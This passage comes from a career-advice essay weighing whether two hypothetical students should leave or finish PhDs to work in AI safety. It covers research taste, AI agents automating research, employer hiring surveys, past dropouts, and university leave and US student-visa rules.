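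Ruth would find the switch harder if she had to move from chemistry to a machine learning group, where she might have to reapply for funding. A commenter on Gleave's post said that many of the academics willing to supervise safety research were leaving for industry. If she finds a willing supervisor, she should ask their current students how good the mentoring is and how freely students choose projects. Gleave thinks an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit probably beats a PhD at a low-ranked programme where nobody works on safety, so joining just any machine learning group wouldn't be enough reason to stay in a PhD.

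A fellowship could also supply some of the missing mentoring. One commenter thought many experienced researchers would gladly give a newcomer half an hour a week, which is Gleave's minimum. Another replied that MATS provides weekly mentoring only for a limited time, and that developing good taste probably takes years. A few months of mentoring in AI safety may still be worth more to Ruth than several years of it in chemistry, even if it is too short to make her a research lead.

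### Whether AI will make the skill less scarce

All of this depends on research taste still being scarce when the student has learned it. Recent experiments give some reason to doubt that it will be. In an August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing them on benchmarks and building on each other's results.

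For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, and the humans closed 20%.

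The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't see results and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A second experiment seems more relevant to research training. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let the agents improve on them. These runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, so an experienced researcher's starting idea added nothing noticeable even when agents did all the iterating.

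That weakens the case for spending years learning to invent methods for well-defined problems. But people still had to choose the problems and benchmarks, and when agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to that kind of judgement by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and comparing their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. The best model matched those preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for other human researchers. The margin of error was about ten percentage points either way, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

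A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers also agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Baig and colleagues raised this to 77% by having them discuss the proposals, keeping only judgements they felt strongly about and dropping pairs with similar scores. Some of the proposals may have been about equally good, but the low initial agreement still casts some doubt on the idea that an experienced mentor can quickly tell which proposals are promising. If mentors disagree that much, a student who hears from one every week may mostly learn that mentor's preferences.

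Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks and let them design a series of experiments, while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Similarly, in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better political science studies than those a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

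The split may not hold everywhere. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning et al., 2026) had models write proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but did much worse on concrete approaches. But this comparison measures how well a model anticipates a research community, and a good proposal might be one that nobody else thought of.

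All this could be a reason to get more training, if that training teaches students to choose between research directions. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. If agents can now do much of that research, the scarce skill is choosing between directions. One person with good judgement could direct many agents, so any improvement in that judgement would affect much more research than it used to. A PhD that taught it well might then be worth more than Gleave thought. But he says PhDs teach this part of research taste badly, at least where nobody nearby works on safety.

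The same results could also be a reason to leave now. People may have better judgement than AI for only a few more years, and a student who spends those years training could graduate after AI has caught up. On Sherburn's measure of efficiency, the best models have doubled their score about every three months since December 2025. Their final results on the tasks have doubled about every 15 months, which is much slower but still fast compared with four years of a PhD. Omar already has some judgement about safety research, and that judgement may be most useful next year.

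Agents also change how people can learn. Gleave's case for mentors depends partly on experiments taking six months. If an agent can test an idea in an afternoon, a beginner can learn from hundreds of results, whether or not they are at a university. Chen and colleagues estimate that running an agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus GPU rental. Many university groups could afford that, which also weakens the complaint about computing power. Agents won't help much with questions that no benchmark can score, such as which dangers deserve attention first. On those questions, Ruth and Omar would still need experienced people to argue with, and they should go wherever they can find them.

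## What the degree is worth to employers, and whether one can go back

Even if Omar would learn little in his last year, he might want the doctorate because it would help him get jobs later. How much it would help depends on how an employer uses it. Professorships and some research scientist and government posts require one. Some employers can't easily judge a candidate's ability, so they rely on the university's judgement instead. The years in a PhD also produce direct proof of ability: papers, code and references from people who have worked with the student. If Omar left, he would keep that proof, but he would be ineligible for jobs that require a doctorate and would have weaker evidence of a university's judgement to show other employers.

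*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a late 2024 post for junior safety researchers, says that government agencies tend to care much more about credentials than small start-ups do, and that larger organisations often can't judge technical ability without an academic signal. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, by a former student, says that AI companies and safety organisations mostly don't care, but allows that a doctorate adds credibility in governance and may help people rise in some organisations. So Omar has more reason to finish if he might later want to work for a government than if he expects to stay in nonprofits.

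PhD students can show employers some of what the degree signals before they graduate. 80,000 Hours advises in its guide to the field, *AI safety technical research*, that having a PhD, or "being the sort of person that could get one", helps show that someone suits the work. Ruth's admission to her PhD program is some evidence that she is that sort of person.

The guide also describes two employers' tests that don't involve a degree. Google DeepMind was interested in interviewing research engineers who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to meet anyone who could write a complex new feature for a major machine learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work. Ruth could attempt a 300-hour replication alongside her chemistry in about 30 weeks, at ten hours a week. But these tests predate good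 coding agents. MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, heard in late 2025 that teams were moving towards agents that build entire features on their own. A working replication is now weaker evidence of Ruth's ability than it would have been before, so she should be ready to explain which decisions were hers.

### What employers told 80,000 Hours and MATS

In 2025, Benjamin Todd and a colleague asked 38 leaders of organisations working on AI risk about their hiring. According to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, several thought that someone talented, or with one to three years' experience in a relevant skill, might need only a fellowship or an introductory AI safety course from BlueDot before being hired. For policy roles, one to three years of general policy experience seemed to be plenty. The respondents strongly urged applicants to publish their work as blog posts, videos or useful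 tools. They had the most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI.

No doctorate appears on that list, but this is weak evidence that doctorates don't matter. The summary gives no counts, so "several" could mean four people or twenty. The remark about courses also excludes technical AI research, which is the work a PhD student is most likely to want.

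MATS covered technical research better. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical safety, and found that the field is short of senior people who can supervise juniors. Each supervisor can mentor only a few people before the quality suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision, and they want good evidence because they have little room for hiring mistakes. The best evidence is having worked with the candidate or hearing from a trusted colleague who has, which employers weighted above credentials, interviews and even publications.

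An applicant's reference has to come from someone whose standards the employer knows. One interviewee complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant". A safety researcher who has mentored many people, and can say where the applicant ranks among them, tells the employer much more.

MATS chose the organisations itself and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. It also runs a fellowship, so it has an interest in its conclusion that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. Its account of references is still believable, because a manager with no time to train people has an obvious reason to prefer someone a trusted colleague has already tested.

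All this helps Omar. The team that made him an offer has already decided he is worth its supervisors' time, so the degree would add little to his case there. A year of good work with the team would also earn him a reference that other safety organisations trust. If he stays in the PhD and the offer can't be deferred for a year, he might not get one from another team, even with a doctorate.

Ruth has the opposite problem. If she resigns, she joins a large group of juniors whom organisations struggle to supervise, and her reference will come from a chemist they have never heard of. Finishing the PhD won't solve this either unless she spends some of the four years working with people in AI safety, so finding a collaborator there matters more than whether she resigns or finishes.

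Ruth's prospects may also change while she studies. Most of MATS's technical interviewees wanted people at the time who could quickly run experiments on an established agenda. But organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical work and more people with research taste and strategic judgement. Ruth would graduate near the end of that period. A reader asked how well MATS's 2024 report had predicted demand and was told that nobody had formally checked, so she shouldn't plan around the exact dates.

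### People who left

*PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) presents two people who left PhDs and went to OpenAI. One of them, Daniel Ziegler, started a machine learning PhD at Stanford with a strong computer science background but almost no machine learning. He went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot of catching up to do, no vision of his own for useful safety research, and a medical scare that turned out to be a false alarm.

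He took a couple of months to think and do small projects, then spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI. With a housemate, he worked through a list of about 50 key papers on deep reinforcement learning, reading one or two a day and reproducing a handful, sometimes coding for 12 hours a day. OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, both offered him jobs, and he chose OpenAI's safety team.

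Catherine Olsson left a computational neuroscience PhD at New York University after three years, with a master's degree. She was unhappy despite having a good laboratory and a good project, and eventually realised that she could leave without knowing why she was unhappy. She wrote to Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder she knew slightly from MIT, and learned that the company was hiring software engineers. She later moved to Google Brain.

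Both had studied computer science at MIT, and both entered the field when it was unusually easy to get in. OpenAI's safety team had about six people at the time and had just advertised for a general software engineer who didn't need to know any machine learning. Olsson limited her advice to the situation in 2018. A student who repeated Ziegler's six weeks of training today would face far more competition and would be preparing partly for work that employers expect to give to AI agents.

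*How to become an AI safety researcher*, a 2022 post based on conversations with eleven researchers, gives a larger set of histories. Three of the researchers had dropped out of PhDs, and almost all the others had finished one or were still doing one. William Saunders had a master's degree and a year and a half at Google before he started a PhD in machine learning. He left before writing a thesis, worked on alignment at a research organisation called Ought, and then joined OpenAI's alignment team. Justin Shovelain left his PhD after joining a fellowship at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. He later cofounded Convergence, where he worked on strategy. Saunders already had industry experience when he left his PhD, and Shovelain already had a fellowship.

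Readers doubted that the sample was typical. One looked up research staff and found that one in eight at Redwood Research had at least started a PhD, compared with five of eleven at MIRI and half at the Alignment Research Center. Someone at Anthropic reported that 12 of 24 technical staff had PhDs when they checked, nine of them in physics and none in machine learning. That should encourage anyone finishing a doctorate in another science, though Anthropic was very small then.

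None of these figures show how likely a student who leaves is to succeed. The post warns of survivorship bias. Everyone interviewed already had a place in or near the field, so the sample excludes people who left a PhD and never found safety work. It could include three leavers among eleven researchers whether half of those who leave succeed or only one in fifty does. The bias affects the graduates too, since the post omits people who finished a PhD and then couldn't get into the field.

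Failures are harder to find because fewer people write about them. One exception is *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), whose author spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher. The author had a bachelor's degree and hadn't left a PhD, so this case is about independent research rather than dropping out. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano funded nine months of the work at $5,000 a month, a rate the author set. The results weren't good enough to get more funding from him, two funds rejected applications, and the author gave up. A research camp had accepted their proposal, but they couldn't afford to go.

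They blamed gaps in their mathematics, machine learning and research skills, and their habit of starting each project in a new area. They also lived in southern Japan, far from anyone who might have vouched for them. Omar would have few of these problems, but Ruth would have several if she left to work alone. She may also find it harder to get funding than they did. According to *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, funding for independent research had become significantly harder to get by late 2024.

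### What 80,000 Hours now advises

80,000 Hours still treats a PhD as practically the default for people who want to become research leads, since the vast majority of leads have one. It says research contributors can also work their way up to lead, and that the line between the two roles is blurring at some large AI companies. Like Gleave, it often prefers engineering jobs for people who want to remain contributors. It also agrees with Lawsen that fit matters more than timelines.

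According to the same guide, people may need several years to build up skills, although exceptionally talented people from other quantitative fields have sometimes moved into AI safety in less than a year. By May 2026, the organisation was talking about months, and Todd's interview with Qureshi comes with a recommendation for *How to get into AI safety in 3 months*, a guide by Matt Beard, one of the organisation's advisers. Todd said he was shocked in February when people with some of the best forecasting records gave a 10% chance that AI research would be automated that year.

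The organisation's advice has become more urgent, but it also covers different jobs. Todd's figure of a couple of months was for roles such as operations and policy, not for becoming a research lead. A student who would be happy running an organisation has good reason to question staying in the laboratory, while one who wants to set research agendas should also read the older guide.

Todd also doesn't think everyone should plan for the shortest timelines. He describes scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and points out that a new graduate has much less influence today than a senior government official. The official should therefore probably act now, while a graduate may do better to prepare for a later date unless a good opening already exists.

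### Staying with a plan to leave later

80,000 Hours, like Lawsen, reassures prospective students that they can drop out if timelines shorten. The value of that option depends on how quickly the student could then start doing useful work.

Suppose Ruth stays in her PhD until she sees clear evidence that AI will take over safety research in 12 months. If she then needs eight months to learn machine learning and find a job, she gets four months of useful work. If she has prepared and needs only two months, she gets ten. With six months' warning, she gets four months if she has prepared and none if she hasn't. She would also be applying alongside everyone else who had waited for the same evidence, to teams that already have too few supervisors.

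A student who stays for this reason should prepare to leave quickly by learning the necessary skills, meeting possible employers and applying for fellowships before there is any emergency. They should also write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. Forecasters shortened their timelines sharply in the autumn of 2026, and a student who didn't find that sufficient should decide what would be, because otherwise they can easily keep postponing the decision and never leave.

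Leaving keeps options open too, but only if the university will have the student back.

### Taking leave

A leave of absence is the easiest way to keep a place, though the rules vary. Under Stanford's *Voluntary Leaves of Absence for Graduate Students*, students can, with their department's approval, take up to a year away and then apply for another, up to two years in total. New students can't take leave in their first quarter, so leaving after two weeks, as Ziegler did, would be a problem under the current rules. Leave doesn't normally extend the deadline for finishing the degree, and students can't complete official requirements while they are away. Omar would need to check when his candidacy would expire, and he couldn't count on defending his thesis during his year at the safety team.

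Leave also costs money. According to Stanford's *Leaves of Absence*, a more detailed policy last updated in 2019, students on leave can't hold assistantships or most fellowships from the university, and they generally lose university housing. If they come back on time, they don't have to reapply or pay a fee. If they miss the date, the university discontinues their programme, and they have to apply for reinstatement and pay a substantial fee if they succeed. The right to return doesn't guarantee that a supervisor will still have funding for them, so Omar should get a written answer about that.

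Stanford is fairly generous about leave. Olsson would have left her PhD after two years, but New York University was stricter, so she spent a third year trying to make it work. A student who can't take leave may stay much longer than they want to, because the only alternative is to resign.

Stanford's continuous enrolment requirement doesn't cover the summer, and MATS mentions three-month projects, so Ruth might be able to do a fellowship between academic years if her supervisor and funder agree. It would give her a reference that safety employers trust. It might not show whether she could lead research, because some of the people MATS interviewed found three months too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision.

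### Resigning and applying again

Students who resign outright may have to compete for a new place. Most of the deadlines in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* fall around mid-December, for programmes that start the following September. Someone who resigned in January 2027 and regretted it in February would usually have to wait about 19 months, until September 2028, though some British programmes accept spring applications from people with their own funding. 80,000 Hours thinks a place in a top-20 machine learning programme probably requires something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference.

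This matters less to Ruth than it might seem. She doesn't want to return to chemistry, and moving to machine learning at another university would mean a new application whether or not she resigned. She can apply while still enrolled, which costs around $80 per programme and takes a few days to a few weeks of work. An offer would give her somewhere to go if a fellowship didn't lead to a job. Omar has more to lose, because he might have to repeat years of work in a new programme to get a degree he was one year from finishing.

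Both of them would need references, which is one reason to leave on good terms. The post warns that dropping out can upset an adviser and make things harder for other safety researchers who want to work with that adviser. Omar's adviser may be someone whose opinion safety employers trust, so leaving on bad terms could weaken the recommendation that would help him most. Ruth's adviser has little influence in AI safety but might still write one of the letters she needs for another PhD. Both should talk to their advisers about leaving before they have an exit date, and ask what work they could finish or hand over first.

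They should also ask about leaving with a master's degree, as Olsson did. A master's won't satisfy an employer who requires a doctorate, but it gives the student a credential for the time spent, and some students may need only a few more courses to get it.

### Students on visas

Leave is much less useful for foreign students in the United States. Carnegie Mellon's *Leave of Absence, Suspension, Dismissal & More* warns that students can't lawfully remain in the country on F-1 or J-1 status, the usual student statuses, during an approved leave. It advises F-1 students to depart within 15 days of requesting leave. A foreign student therefore can't rely on student status to try a job in San Francisco while on leave. They could try one in London or their home country, find an employer willing to sponsor a work visa, or stay enrolled and seek permission for an internship.

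Returning on a student visa becomes harder after five months away. The State Department's *Student Visa Validity Following a Break in Studies*, archived in 2009, treats a student visa as invalid once its holder has spent more than five months abroad without studying, even if the visa hasn't expired. Universities still use this limit. In an example from Emory's *Leave of Absence and Withdrawal*, a student who has been abroad for less than five months asks to resume in January, but the request to reactivate their record fails because more than five months will have passed since they were last enrolled full-time, in the spring.

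A long absence also affects foreign students' right to work. According to Fordham's *International Students Taking a Leave of Absence*, those who are away for more than five months must study full-time for two terms after they return before they can use CPT or OPT, the schemes that let them work in their field. If Omar were a foreign student and took a year's leave with one year of his PhD left, he would regain that right only around the time he graduated.

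F-1 students who complete their programme or practical training get a 60-day grace period, according to *Special Message*, a US government guide to student status. Finishing a master's degree before leaving could therefore give a foreign student several more weeks in the country than a leave of absence would. But resigning means giving up what one commenter on the 2024 post called one of the easiest routes to long-term permission to work in the United States.

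The rules nearly became stricter in 2026. In *Judge Strikes Down Trump’s New Visa Limit on Foreign Students*, Rahman (2026) reported in November that a federal judge had thrown out a regulation that would have admitted most foreign students for no more than four years at a time. It would have required those in longer PhDs to apply for an extension to finish. It would also have restricted changes of programme, which could have stopped a foreign student in Ruth's position from moving from chemistry to machine learning.
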